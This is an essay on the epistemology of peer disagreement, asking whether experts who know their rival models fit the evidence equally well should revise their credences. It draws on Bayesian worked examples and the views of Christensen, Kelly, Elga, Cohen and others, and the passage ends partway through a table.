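# When experts should keep or revise their credences in the face of rival models that fit the evidence equally well

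## What are experts disagreeing about when their models fit equally well?

Peer disagreement is a topic in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. It concerns what to think after learning that someone equally well placed has looked at the same evidence and reached a different view. Philosophers began to work on it as a group only in the 21st century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). Philosophers of science have a related and older topic, underdetermination, which occurs when the available evidence does not settle which of several rival theories to believe. The two topics meet when experts disagree because they rely on different models that fit the evidence equally well.

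In 1975 a group led by P. B. Price claimed that magnetic monopoles exist (objects with a north or a south pole but not both). Alvarez and other physicists at Berkeley rejected the claim. Sociologists who studied the controversy argued that the data fitted the monopole theory and a rival theory equally well. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) retell this dispute in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, but their main example comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College and Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's Public Health Agency, disagreed about the infection fatality rate (roughly, the share of infected people who die). They had much the same data, mainly from China and Italy, and neither changed his mind. Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that the evidence may have left this question open too, which is a weaker claim than saying it fitted both views equally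 well.

### The terms of the debate

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A forecaster who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.55 in rain. Belief, disbelief and suspended judgement are too coarse for this debate. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines an atheist and an agnostic who want to meet halfway, but those three categories include nothing between disbelief and suspended judgement. With credences, if the atheist's credence that God exists is 0.1 and the agnostic's is 0.5, they can meet at 0.3.

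An epistemic peer is someone you judge to be in as good a position as you are to get the disputed claim right. In *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, Kraay takes a strict definition from Kelly's earlier work, on which peers know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. On a looser definition, peers are equally likely to be right about the claim, even if their strengths differ. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, defines peers this way, by how good their overall position is. Two economists with the same training and data who disagree about interest rates are peers in the strict sense, while two primatologists whose institutes run experiments quite differently can still be peers in the loose sense. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, admit that the strict definition is an idealisation and that real people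 rarely, if ever, match exactly in evidence and ability.

Conciliation means moving one's credence towards a peer's because the peer disagrees, and steadfastness means keeping one's credence after learning of the disagreement. If a forecaster with a credence of 0.8 learns that a peer's is 0.4, she conciliates by dropping to 0.7 and is steadfast if she stays at 0.8. The equal weight view, the strongest form of conciliation, gives the peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, which would put her at 0.6. The two sides have more in common than these names suggest. Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, points out that nearly everyone on either side thinks some disagreements call for revision and others for little or none.

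Another person's opinion may matter even when both people already have the evidence, because it may be higher-order evidence: evidence about how well someone has assessed the evidence, rather than about the disputed claim itself. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* also uses, is a pilot who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a condition that impairs reasoning while the reasoner still feels clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is evidence about whether she calculated correctly, not about how much fuel is in the tank. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts this with an updated weather forecast, which can lower one's credence in sunshine without suggesting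 that one's earlier reasoning was faulty. Many epistemologists think a peer's disagreement is more like the pilot's altitude than the forecast.

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a claim rational. If the evidence at a trial makes 0.7 the rational credence in guilt, a juror with a credence of 0.69 has made a slight mistake. Permissivism is the opposing thesis that some evidence allows more than one rational credence. Jackson and LaFore (2024), in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, give the example of Stegosaurus. Some palaeobiologists think the plates and spikes on its spine regulated its temperature, others that they were a defence, and others that they helped the animals recognise each other. All of them have the same evidence, and Jackson and LaFore see no reason to call any of them irrational. Permissivism requires only that some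 cases are like this. The version relevant to disputes between experts allows different people to hold different credences on the same evidence. Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, defends a bolder version, on which a single person can have more than one rational attitude to choose from.

### Two experts, two models

Suppose that two models, M1 and M2, bear on whether some event will happen by a set date. M1 gives the event a probability of 0.7 and M2 gives it 0.1. Experts A and B share all their evidence, accept both of those figures, and agree that one of the two models is right. A's credence in M1 is 0.8 and B's is 0.2. Each expert's credence in the event is then the average of the two forecasts, weighted by the expert's credence in each model:

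A: (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58

B: (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22

The remaining ingredient is how well the models fit the evidence. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence under one model divided by its probability under the other, and Bayes' theorem makes it a rule for updating:

odds on M1 after the evidence = odds on M1 before the evidence × Bayes factor

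In this example the Bayes factor is 1, so the evidence leaves A's odds on M1 at 4 to 1 and B's at 1 to 4.

No amount of evidence with a Bayes factor of 1 narrows the gap between A's and B's credences in the event. A Bayes factor of 16 in favour of M1 would have narrowed it from 0.36 to 0.11. B's odds on M1 would have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, and B's credence in the event from 0.22 to 0.58. A's odds would have risen to 64:1, and A's credence in the event to about 0.69.

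A and B disagree only about the credence that M1 deserves apart from the shared evidence, which Bayesians call its prior probability. They agree about the data, how well each model fits, and what each model implies for the event. A may, for example, prefer simpler models or find the mechanism in M1 more plausible than B does. Whether 0.8 and 0.2 can both be rational priors is the dispute over uniqueness again. As Kelly explains, uniqueness in Bayesian terms is the claim that only one prior distribution is rational and that even the slightest departure from it is a fault. At the other extreme, orthodox Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Most of those who want tighter limits still permit many more than one prior.

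### Equal fit, equal support and equal track records

The phrase "equally well supported" covers several different situations, and it is easy to slide between them.

Two models fit equally well when they make the shared evidence equally probable, so the evidence alone favours neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of spending $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Either basket makes a total of $10 certain, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. A friend who knows that you dislike oranges would still bet on the basket with one orange, and the bill gives her no reason not to. According to a University of Edinburgh page on Bayesian inference, two people with different priors should still agree on the strength of the evidence if they agree on what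 they would expect to observe under each hypothesis. The statistician Richard Royall, whose scheme is the subject of Error Statistics' *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), likewise separates the question of what data are evidence for from the question of what to believe, and a Bayes factor of 1 answers only the first.

Equal support is a much stronger relation than equal fit. Two models have equal support when they are equally credible once everything relevant is counted, including prior plausibility and simplicity. If A and B both came to accept that M1 and M2 have equal support, each would put 0.5 on M1 and arrive at (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 for the event, so they would no longer disagree. Equal fit alone doesn't justify giving each model half the credence, because the models must also have been equally plausible to begin with, and A and B disagree about that.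 Jackson and LaFore draw a similar distinction, on which evidence by itself may fail to fix a rational attitude even though the evidence together with a person's standards and background assumptions does fix one. A further, more controversial claim is that everything relevant, taken together, might still fail to fix one.

People, or people using their models, can have equal track records without either of the other two relations holding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janice and Danny often get different answers to their maths homework. In those cases Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and both have been wrong 20%. When they next differ, the record gives Danny no reason to favour his own answer, and it contains no information about the particular problem in front of them. Similarly, A and B could have identical forecasting records while M1 fits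 the present evidence far better than M2 does, or A could have a much better record while the models fit equally well.

When an expert judges from a colleague's record whether they are peers, it matters how likely the colleague is to be right if the two disagree. Someone who is very sure that the world is warming may think her colleague Taylor is as likely as she is to be right about it, because she expects Taylor to agree. But she may also think that if Taylor denied it, the odds would be 19 to 1 that Taylor was the one in error. Danny's estimate of Janice's reliability already covers the cases in which they disagree, so he has no such reservation about her.

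### When both experts know that the fit is equal

The known-adequacy condition, a label introduced in this report, requires that both experts know that the rival models fit the shared evidence equally well. The most similar condition in the literature is Nathan King's acknowledgement condition. As Kraay describes it, this requires the two parties to have good reason to think that they disagree, that they have the same evidence, and that they are equally disposed to respond to it well. King's condition concerns the people rather than their models.

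Two models can fit the evidence equally well without either expert knowing it. An expert might start with B's odds of 1 to 4 on M1 but miscalculate the Bayes factor as 16 when it is really 1. This expert would end up at odds of 4 to 1, with a credence of 0.8 in M1 and 0.58 in the event. These are the same credences as A's, but A did not reach them through a mistake about the evidence. Experts can rule out a misjudgement of relative fit as the source of their difference only if they both know that the Bayes factor is 1.

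Knowing that two models fit equally well also takes more than a best guess that they do. Worsnip notices a similar ambiguity in talk about peers. I may rate your reliability and mine as equal because I have almost no evidence about either, yet think it unlikely that they really are equal. Similarly, an expert who thinks the Bayes factor is either 4 or 1/4, with equal probability, has no reason to say that the evidence favours M1 or that it favours M2. But she is certain that the models do not fit equally well, so she does not meet the condition. How anyone could establish equal fit is a separate and hard question.

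The condition doesn't settle whether the other expert's credence is reasonable. In a case Kelly describes, my credence is 0.7, yours is slightly lower, and each of us recognised all along that the other's credence would be reasonable on the same evidence. But A and B may know that the Bayes factor is 1 without accepting each other's credences as reasonable. B might think that A's odds of 4 to 1 on M1 were absurd from the start.

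### What to believe, how to act and what to work on

Asking whether B should "keep" a credence of 0.22 can mean asking whether the disagreement gives B a reason to change it, or whether 0.22 is a rational credence for B to end up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a man whose bias has convinced him that Japan is a totalitarian state. He sees film of Japanese police beating protesters and correctly concludes that it gives him no reason to become less sure. His belief is still irrational, even though he responded reasonably to the film. Likewise, an expert with a badly chosen prior could respond to a disagreement without error and still end up with a poor credence.

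Choosing what to do differs from choosing what to believe because it does not allow suspended judgement. A doctor whose colleagues all regard surgery and medication as a close call can decline to believe that either is better, but if she waits, she has in effect chosen against surgery. People with different credences can also make the same choice. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 if the event happens. Going by expected cost, it is worth buying at any credence above 0.1, so A at 0.58 and B at 0.22 should both buy it. If it costs 3, the threshold rises to 0.3 and only A should buy it.

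Which model to work on is a separate question from which model is more probable. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose view Kraay defends, argues that people cannot choose their beliefs and that the debate should be about acceptance instead. In her sense, accepting a claim means being willing to use it as a premise, or as a basis for action when the aim is to find something out. An expert can accept a model in this sense even if she thinks it is probably wrong. For example, if too few others were testing M1, B could spend the next five years developing it while giving it a credence of 0.2.

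## Does known equal fit remove the reason to revise?

Many arguments for conciliation assume that one of the two people who disagree has probably made a mistake. Christensen (2007) gives a well-known example in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. You and four friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You and one of the friends each do the sum in your head. You become highly confident that each share is $43, and she becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two of you have done this many times and nearly always agree, and when you have differed, she has been right as often as you have. Neither of you is unusually tired, has drunk more wine than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual.

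Christensen thinks it is clear that you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He also thinks, though he admits this is less obvious, that you should give the two figures about the same credence. Each credence could be below 0.5, since you could both be wrong. For example, if each of you had been right in 45% of your past disagreements, each figure would get 0.45.

### The argument from error

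Borge and Lo Guercio (2021), in *Learning from Scientific Disagreement*, set out the general argument behind verdicts like this one. It has three premises:

- **Uniqueness.** The evidence makes exactly one credence rational, so if two people respond to it with different credences, at least one of them has misjudged it.
- **Peerhood.** Each of them is as likely as the other to be the one who misjudged it.
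- **Independence.** When either of them judges how far to trust the other, they may not use the reasoning that led them to their own answer.

If all three are true, each person should revise, because each has a reason to suspect their own credence and no legitimate basis for attributing the mistake to the other.

In the restaurant case, uniqueness is hardly in doubt, because only one figure follows from the bill, and a long record supports the claim that your friend is your peer. Independence is the controversial premise. Without it, you could reason that your share is $43, that your friend said $45, and that she has therefore made a mistake and you can ignore her. The epistemologist Richard Foley defends something close to this in a passage that Christensen quotes. He writes that another person's opinion loses its initial credibility when it conflicts with mine, because "by my lights, the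 person has become unreliable". But anybody can use this reasoning. Cocchiaro and Trpin point out that a bachelor's student in mathematics could use it to dismiss two professors with Fields Medals.

Independence still allows you to favour yourself on other grounds. If your friend had drunk a bottle of wine and you had drunk water, you could take that into account. *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View* (2009) explains how the philosopher Adam Elga, who defends the equal weight view, allows for this in his precise statement of it. On his statement, your credence should match how likely you would have thought the claim before working through it, given what you have since learned about the circumstances in which the two of you judged it. Those circumstances include the wine but not the details of your own calculation.

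Experts seldom disagree about sums with one correct answer, so Christensen adds a case about the weather. Two meteorologists studied together, have the same data and know the same models, but applying the models takes judgement about which past situations resemble the present one. One arrives at a credence of 0.55 in rain tomorrow and the other at 0.45. Their past forecasts have been equally accurate. Christensen again thinks that each should move towards the other. But the data don't entail either outcome, and someone could deny that they make exactly one credence rational. Uniqueness is therefore a substantive assumption in this case, and those who argue from equal fit for holding steady reject it.

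### Elga's horse race and Kelly's reply

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a separate argument against favouring yourself. You and a friend watch a race between Horse A and Horse B, and you think beforehand that you are equally good judges of a finish. You become confident that A won, and she becomes equally confident that B did. If it were reasonable for you to be 70% confident that you were right, you would have some evidence that you had judged this race correctly and she had not, and so some evidence that you were the better judge. But you would have gained that evidence merely by learning that you disagree, without anyone looking at a photograph of the finish.

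The absurdity is easier to see over a series of races. After ten disagreements, without checking any of the results, you would expect to have been right in seven and could start to think of yourself as the better judge. If your friend followed the same policy, she would expect the same of herself. Together you would expect fourteen correct verdicts in ten races, although at most one of you can have been right in each.

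Here Elga argues against what he calls the extra weight view, on which your own assessment deserves extra weight because it is yours. Someone could instead resist the equal weight view by saying that an assessment deserves more weight if it is in fact correct. Kelly defended a view of this kind in earlier work and now defends a more moderate version, which he calls the total evidence view.

Kelly imagines two people who have the same substantial body of evidence but credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in a hypothesis. The evidence in fact makes the hypothesis quite unlikely. The person at 0.2 has recognised this, while the person at 0.8 has badly overestimated how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they should make equally large revisions when only one of them has made a mistake. After they compare notes,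 they still have all their original evidence, plus two new facts about what each of them concluded. On the equal weight view, those two facts alone determine what their credences should be, and the original evidence makes no difference.

Kelly describes two people who both misjudge the evidence. It makes 0.3 the rational credence, but one of them arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference and end up at 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for them to have, but splitting the difference seems too easy a way to acquire a reasonable credence.

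Kelly still thinks the person who was right should give the other's opinion some weight. In another of his examples, a mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time. Each tells her that it is unsound. By the end she should be less sure than she was before she showed it to them, since she has no infallible way of telling that the mistake is theirs. If the whole community's disagreement should lower her confidence, then a single colleague's should lower it a little. But the proof is still strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to appreciate it needn't move her halfway to his opinion. In the two-person case, where the opposing opinions are about equally strong evidence, Kelly expects the reasonable credence to fall between 0.5 and whatever the original evidence supported. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions make up more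 of the total evidence and eventually outweigh the rest.

This lets Kelly distinguish the horse race from cases with more evidence. The spectators have almost nothing to go on except how the finish looked to each of them, whereas someone who has correctly read a large body of data has better grounds for thinking her friend mistaken than the bare fact that they disagree. But people who have misread their data usually feel that they have such grounds too. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same to the person doing it, but denies that this makes their conclusions equally reasonable.

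Kelly's reply is of little help to experts who know that their models fit equally well. Take A and B from the previous section, who have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in model M1 and agree that the Bayes factor between M1 and M2 is 1. Kelly's asymmetry arises when the evidence favours one person's credence and only that person has noticed. But A and B's shared evidence favours neither model, and both know this. If A wants to claim that she, rather than B, has judged correctly, her claim must be about how plausible M1 was before the evidence came in.

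### The steadfast argument from equal fit

If the evidence permits more than one credence, two people can disagree without either having misjudged it. Uniqueness, the first premise of the argument from error, is then false, so the argument fails. Douven (2009), in *Uniqueness Revisited*, presents the argument much as above: because only one response to the evidence is rational, known disagreement with a peer gives you as much reason to suspect yourself as to suspect her. Borge and Lo Guercio list Douven among the defenders of steadfastness who reply by rejecting uniqueness. Kelly suspects that the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. If so, it is a much bolder view than the restaurant case suggests.

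Jackson and LaFore link permissivism to science by treating underdetermination as a form of it. Borge and Lo Guercio describe how such a case could arise. Scientists can often settle a dispute with a new experiment, but when no further evidence would decide between two theories, they turn to features such as simplicity and explanatory power. If one scientist cares more about simplicity and another about explanatory power, both can assess the evidence correctly and still disagree about which theory to believe.

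The argument is strongest in the example of A and B. Because the Bayes factor is 1, A's odds on M1 stay at 4 to 1 and B's at 1 to 4. Given those odds, A should have a credence of 0.58 in the event and B a credence of 0.22. If B had announced 0.5 instead, A would have had reason to suspect a mistake, because B would have needed a Bayes factor of 8 to reach that credence. Correct updating on the same evidence can produce both 0.58 and 0.22, whereas in the restaurant example correct arithmetic on the same bill can't produce both $43 and $45.

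But this doesn't show that both credences are rational. Cocchiaro and Trpin distinguish extreme permissivism, on which the evidence puts no limits on what to believe, from moderate permissivism, on which it permits only a limited range of credences. They think the moderate kind suits science better. On the moderate view, someone who learns of a disagreement may still have reason to worry that her credence is outside the range. For example, A's and B's credences in M1 are 0.6 apart, so if the rational range is narrower than that, at least one of them is outside it. A and B can't infer how wide the range is from the fact that the Bayes factor is 1. Cocchiaro and Trpin reply that there is often no good reason to assume that either scientist is outside it. They find it plausible that Ferguson and Giesecke were both within it when they disagreed about the fatality rate of COVID-19. Their reply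 seems fair when two credences are close together, but weaker when they are as far apart as A's and B's.

In *Some Problems With Steadfast Strategies for Rational Disagreement*, Vahid (2014) criticizes Marc Moffett's earlier attempt to defend steadfastness by appeal to underdetermination. One objection is that calling theories underdetermined only repeats the claim that reasonable people can disagree about them, without explaining it. This has some force against the idea that the same evidence could justify both believing a claim and believing its negation. It has less force for credences, because different priors do explain why A's and B's differ.

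Vahid's other objection is more serious. Underdetermination can at most explain why both people were reasonable before they learned of each other's views, whereas conciliationists are asking what they should do afterwards. The Bayesian version of the argument has the same gap. Learning that B disagrees gives A further evidence, and a Bayes factor of 1 for the data they share doesn't determine how much that evidence should count.

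Moffett tries to fill the gap with the philosopher Lawrence Sklar's principle that it is reasonable to keep a hypothesis even after learning of an alternative that the evidence supports equally. Vahid answers that conciliationists reject this principle, so Moffett can't simply assume it. Moffett also says that people who hold on to their beliefs are better able to develop and refine theories, but helping inquiry progress doesn't make the beliefs any more likely to be true.

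### Randomised trials and the limits of Independence

Borge and Lo Guercio want a defence of steadfastness that doesn't depend on rejecting uniqueness. Instead, they deny that Independence holds in every dispute, and use a disagreement about medical evidence as their example.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison group, so that neither doctors nor patients can influence who gets the treatment. Supporters of evidence-based medicine rank such trials above observational studies, reasoning about biological mechanisms, and expert judgement. A trial can show that treated patients do better without showing why. Supporters of the Russo–Williamson thesis hold that establishing a cause also requires evidence of a mechanism, because a correlation with no plausible mechanism is likely to be spurious.

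Each side has respectable arguments. Critics of the ranking say that randomisation evens out the differences between groups only in large trials, and that a treatment may not work as well for patients unlike those in the trial. Critics of mechanistic reasoning say that researchers often understand mechanisms only in part, and find it hard to tell how mechanisms interact in the body. Suppose two equally able doctors read the same well-run trial and agree about everything in it. One believes the treatment works, and the other suspends judgement until someone finds a mechanism. Borge and Lo Guercio think both have assessed the evidence as well as anyone could.

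They trace the disagreement to what they call epistemic perspectives. A person's epistemic perspective is her policy for getting from evidence to belief, including how she ranks kinds of evidence and theoretical virtues. A perspective is fundamental for her if she has no deeper policy by which to judge it. Their argument for steadfastness then runs as follows:

1. If two people disagree because their fundamental perspectives differ, each can judge the other's perspective only by using her own.
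2. A reasonable fundamental perspective must rate itself at least as highly as its rivals. Borge and Lo Guercio adapt this from the philosopher David Lewis. If a method led you to believe a claim and also recommended a rival method that would lead you to deny it, you couldn't follow it coherently.
3. So each of them will find her own perspective at least as good as the other's, and may keep both it and the belief to which it led her.

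In such a dispute, neither person can assess the other in the neutral way that Independence requires, so Borge and Lo Guercio conclude that the principle doesn't hold there.

A conciliationist could object that conciliation is part of her fundamental perspective and that she can use it to settle the dispute. Borge and Lo Guercio answer with an argument from Elga's later work. Peers also disagree about conciliation, so if she made it a fundamental rule for every dispute, the rule would at some point require her to give it up.

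A larger worry is that bad policies also look good by their own standards. Someone who expects the future to be unlike the past could use that policy to predict that it will start working, because it has always failed. Borge and Lo Guercio acknowledge in a footnote that a method's looking good by its own standards may carry no epistemic weight. If so, the lack of neutral ground could equally be a reason for both parties to suspend judgement.

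Houghton (2025), in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, thinks judges should suspend belief when opinion among their peers is roughly balanced. For example, legal experts disagree about whether a law that says "No vehicles in the park" covers bicycles, because they have different theories of how to read a statute. William Baude and Ryan Doerfler argue that judges have little reason to give weight to colleagues whose methods are very different from their own, because disagreement with them is predictable and therefore "old news". Houghton replies that their definition of a peer is too narrow and would be implausible in other fields, such as science. He also argues that judges beg the question when they use their own method to dismiss a rival's opinion.

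A and B also learn nothing new from their disagreement, since each could have predicted the other's credence from the other's prior. But this predictability is only a reason not to revise twice for the same disagreement. If A has never allowed for the fact that good experts start from B's prior, then having long known about them is no reason not to revise now.

It is also doubtful that the dispute over trials is a case of known equal fit, though it could be a dispute about priors alone. Suppose both doctors agree that the trial result is 16 times as probable if the treatment works as it is if the treatment does nothing. The first doctor starts with even odds and ends with a credence of about 0.94 that it works. The second knows of no mechanism, starts at odds of 1 to 16, and ends with a credence of 0.5. Both then know how strong the evidence is and differ only in their priors, as A and B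 do. But a supporter of the Russo–Williamson thesis may reject the figure of 16 because they think spurious results are common when there is no known mechanism. The doctors would then disagree about the strength of the evidence, which the known-adequacy condition requires them to agree on.

### Equal fit or equal support?

The steadfast argument also has a problem whether "the models are equally good" means that they have equal support or only that they fit the evidence equally well.

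Suppose A and B know that M1 and M2 have equal support. Then, as in the previous section, both should have a credence of 0.5 in each model and 0.40 in the event, so A should revise her 0.58 and B should revise from 0.22. Their disagreement isn't the reason to revise, because A should have been at 0.40 even if she had never heard of B. Splitting the difference, as the equal weight view recommends, also gives 0.40, but only because their credences in M1, 0.8 and 0.2, are equally far from 0.5. If A's credence in M1 had been 0.9, splitting the difference would have given 0.43 for the event, while equal support would still have given 0.40.

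Now suppose A and B know only that the models fit equally well. This leaves their credences unchanged, but it would do the same for any starting credence. An expert who began at odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of M1, or against it, would stay there too. So equal fit can't be what makes A's credence reasonable. A and B disagree only because their priors differ, and each prior needs its own defence.

The argument from error can also apply to the priors. If only one prior is rational, at least one of A and B has the wrong one. If they are equally good at judging how plausible a model is, they are equally likely to be wrong, and under Independence neither may use her own prior to decide who is. Knowing that the models fit equally well rules out a mistake about their relative fit, but not one about their plausibility.

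The diners know they are peers because they have checked many bills. A and B may have much weaker grounds for regarding each other as peers about priors. Their forecasting records may be excellent, but those records reflect their skill with data at least as much as their judgement about which models to favour at the outset. These weaker grounds give A less reason to move towards B, but they don't give her a reason to trust her own prior more than B's.

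A might defend her prior by saying that M1 is simpler, or that it follows from a general theory that has succeeded elsewhere. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin have argued that when a well-established theory entails a hypothesis, this counts as evidence for the hypothesis. Borge and Lo Guercio call this view controversial and deny that it extends to simplicity. But if Laudan and Leplin are right, A offers evidence for M1 when she gives the second defence. She would then have a better case for a high credence, but she would no longer be in a situation of known equal fit.

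A's defence needn't persuade B. Christensen makes this point in a footnote about people who project past patterns into the future in the ordinary way. Philosophers since Hume have doubted that anyone can justify this practice without assuming what is at issue, but that doesn't make it reasonable to do the opposite. So A may have the better prior even if she has no argument for it that B would accept, though she does have to think it is better.

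Christensen describes two doctors treating a gravely ill patient whose symptoms only two theories could explain. Theory A is somewhat simpler, while theory B fits the data a little better. One doctor has a credence of 0.65 in theory A and 0.35 in theory B, and her colleague has the reverse. After a thorough discussion, they find that she gives more weight to simplicity and her colleague gives more weight to fit. Christensen thinks she should conclude that her colleague has given simplicity too little weight, move towards her colleague's credence, or do both. He supposes that the treatment theory A calls for is excruciatingly painful. It would seem wrong for her to prescribe it while admitting that her colleague's credence of 0.35 in theory A has just as much rational support as her own 0.65.

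The theories in this case don't fit the evidence equally well, but the doctors disagree about what should count besides fit, as A and B do.

Believers in uniqueness can hold that there is exactly one rational range of credences in M1, rather than one rational number. Christensen notes that many philosophers would represent the rational attitude by a range when evidence is meagre. If the range ran from 0.2 to 0.8 for M1, it would run from 0.22 to 0.58 for the event, and A and B would both be at fault for being too definite. This possibility is awkward for permissivists, because the intuition that no single number can be right is one of the main attractions of their view.

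### The permissivist's best reply

A permissivist can accept that equal fit does nothing to justify a prior and still say that both priors are rational for another reason. Willard-Kyle (2016), in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, argues that people with the same evidence can rationally reach contradictory conclusions because they weigh theoretical virtues differently. A's odds of 4 to 1 might reflect how much she values simplicity, and B's odds of 1 to 4 how much he values a detailed mechanism. If there is no uniquely correct way to weigh these virtues against each other, neither A nor B has made a mistake about the priors or the data.

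On this account, the first half of the dilemma is no threat, because two credences can be equally rational without the two models being equally credible. A can think that B's credence of 0.2 in M1 is as rational as her own 0.8 and still think, by her own standards, that M1 is much more probable than its rival. It doesn't follow that she should move to 0.5, which would just be the credence of someone with a third set of standards. Known equal fit is still modestly useful, because it lets A and B see that their disagreement comes from their standards and not from a misreading of the evidence. If A already accepts that B's standards are reasonable, learning that B has the credence they lead to gives her no further reason to suspect an error.

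This answer seems to me too strong to dismiss when two experts accept each other's standards. But it depends on that acceptance, which the known-adequacy condition doesn't guarantee.

Willard-Kyle also limits his claim. He argues that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, perhaps without knowing it, and explicitly leaves aside whether peers may go on disagreeing once they find out. Stewart Cohen, whose argument Borge and Lo Guercio report, thinks that finding out matters, because you can't rationally believe that the evidence permits two different credences while holding one of them. The worry is that your choice between the two would then look arbitrary, as it did for the doctor with the painful treatment. Nathan Ballantyne and E. J. Coffman had already examined a similar position, on which evidence can permit more than one attitude but nobody can know this while holding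 one of them. Borge and Lo Guercio credit them with showing that this position is very counterintuitive, and suggest that Cohen's principle would face much the same problem without his further argument.

Permissivists reply to the charge of arbitrariness that A has a reason for her credence of 0.8, since M1 is simpler and she thinks simplicity matters a great deal. But if she says simplicity deserves that much weight, she thinks B gives it too little. If she says this is merely how she weighs things, it is hard to see why a patient should undergo an agonising treatment because of it. Even a satisfactory answer in between would show only that her credence is rational. Cohen's main argument for revision doesn't require anyone to have been irrational, because it depends on which of the two credences is likely to be more accurate.

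## If both experts reason well, does accuracy still require revision?

Two people can both respond rationally to the same evidence and still form credences that differ in accuracy. Cohen bases his main argument for revision in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* on this fact. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the credence and the truth, so lower scores are better. If the event that A and B disagree about happens, A's credence of 0.58 scores about 0.18 and B's credence of 0.22 scores about 0.61. If it doesn't happen, A scores about 0.34 and B about 0.05. One of them will therefore be much more accurate than the other, even if both reasoned well.

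Cohen thinks that A has no reason to expect a better score than B's, because B is her peer. If so, she has evidence that moving her credence towards B's would make it more accurate. This holds under the Brier score for someone who can't tell which forecast is better. Picking one at random gives an average score of 0.39 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't. The midpoint, 0.40, does better in both cases, scoring 0.36 and 0.16.

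Cohen developed this argument in reply to Kelly's case of two people whose credences differ slightly and who have recognised all along that both are reasonable. Kelly asks why either of them should change. Cohen answers that Kelly has overlooked the possibility that a peer's credence is evidence that mine is inaccurate without being evidence that mine is irrational.

This is easiest to see when two people have different evidence. Suppose a reliable third party knows what evidence each of us has and tells us that we have both responded to it rationally. I should still move towards your credence, because it tells me something about the evidence I lack. When we share all our evidence, your credence can't do that. In Cohen's argument, a way of reasoning takes the place of the missing evidence. Your credence shows me that another rational way of reasoning from our evidence leads to a different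 credence, and I have no reason to think that my way is more accurate.

The substitute is weaker than the original. By my own standards, I want to take into account any evidence you have that I lack, but I may already have considered and rejected a way of reasoning that you use and I don't.

### Detectives and thermometers

In *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, Christensen distinguishes two kinds of peer that philosophers, himself included, had tended to conflate. A rationality-peer is as likely as you are to respond rationally to the evidence, while an accuracy-peer is as likely as you are to form an accurate opinion about the disputed claim. A thermometer's reading can give you a reason to change your mind about the temperature, even though the thermometer isn't rational.

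His main example concerns two detectives, Bruno and Callie. They nearly always agree, and when they have confidently reached incompatible conclusions, each has been right equally often. They study the same thick file and suspect different people. Callie suggests that one of them must have misjudged the evidence. An oracle on epistemology then tells them that uniqueness is false and that both of their credences were fully rational.

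Bruno no longer has to worry that he misread the file. But the oracle hasn't changed the record of their past disputes, in which he was right no more often than Callie. If he responds to that record sensibly, he becomes less confident that his suspect is guilty.

Christensen stipulates that Bruno responds sensibly. Under the most permissive form of Bayesianism, any coherent set of priors is rational, so a detective whose priors make Callie's record irrelevant could rationally ignore her. To turn Bruno's response into a general requirement, Christensen considers a stricter view that rules out such priors, along with other strange ones, such as priors that treat finding green emeralds this year as evidence that next year's will be blue. The stricter view still allows rational people to differ over how to weigh simplicity against fit. Christensen doesn't claim to have shown that this view is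 correct, but it is coherent, so someone can be a permissivist about how to weigh simplicity without being a permissivist about how to treat a colleague with an excellent record.

### How much is B's leaning worth?

How far A should move depends on how good a guide B is. Say that an expert leans towards a model if she thinks it the more probable of the two, and let r be the chance that B leans towards the true one. B in fact leans towards M2. The probability of that is r if M2 is true and 1 − r if M1 is true, assuming that B is equally reliable either way. A started at odds of 4 to 1 on M1, so by Bayes' theorem:

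A's new odds on M1 = 4 × (1 − r) / r

B can do the same calculation with A's leaning. If each gives the other the same r, the results are as follows.

| r | A's odds on M1 | A's credence in the event | B's credence in the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | about 2.7 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 1 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

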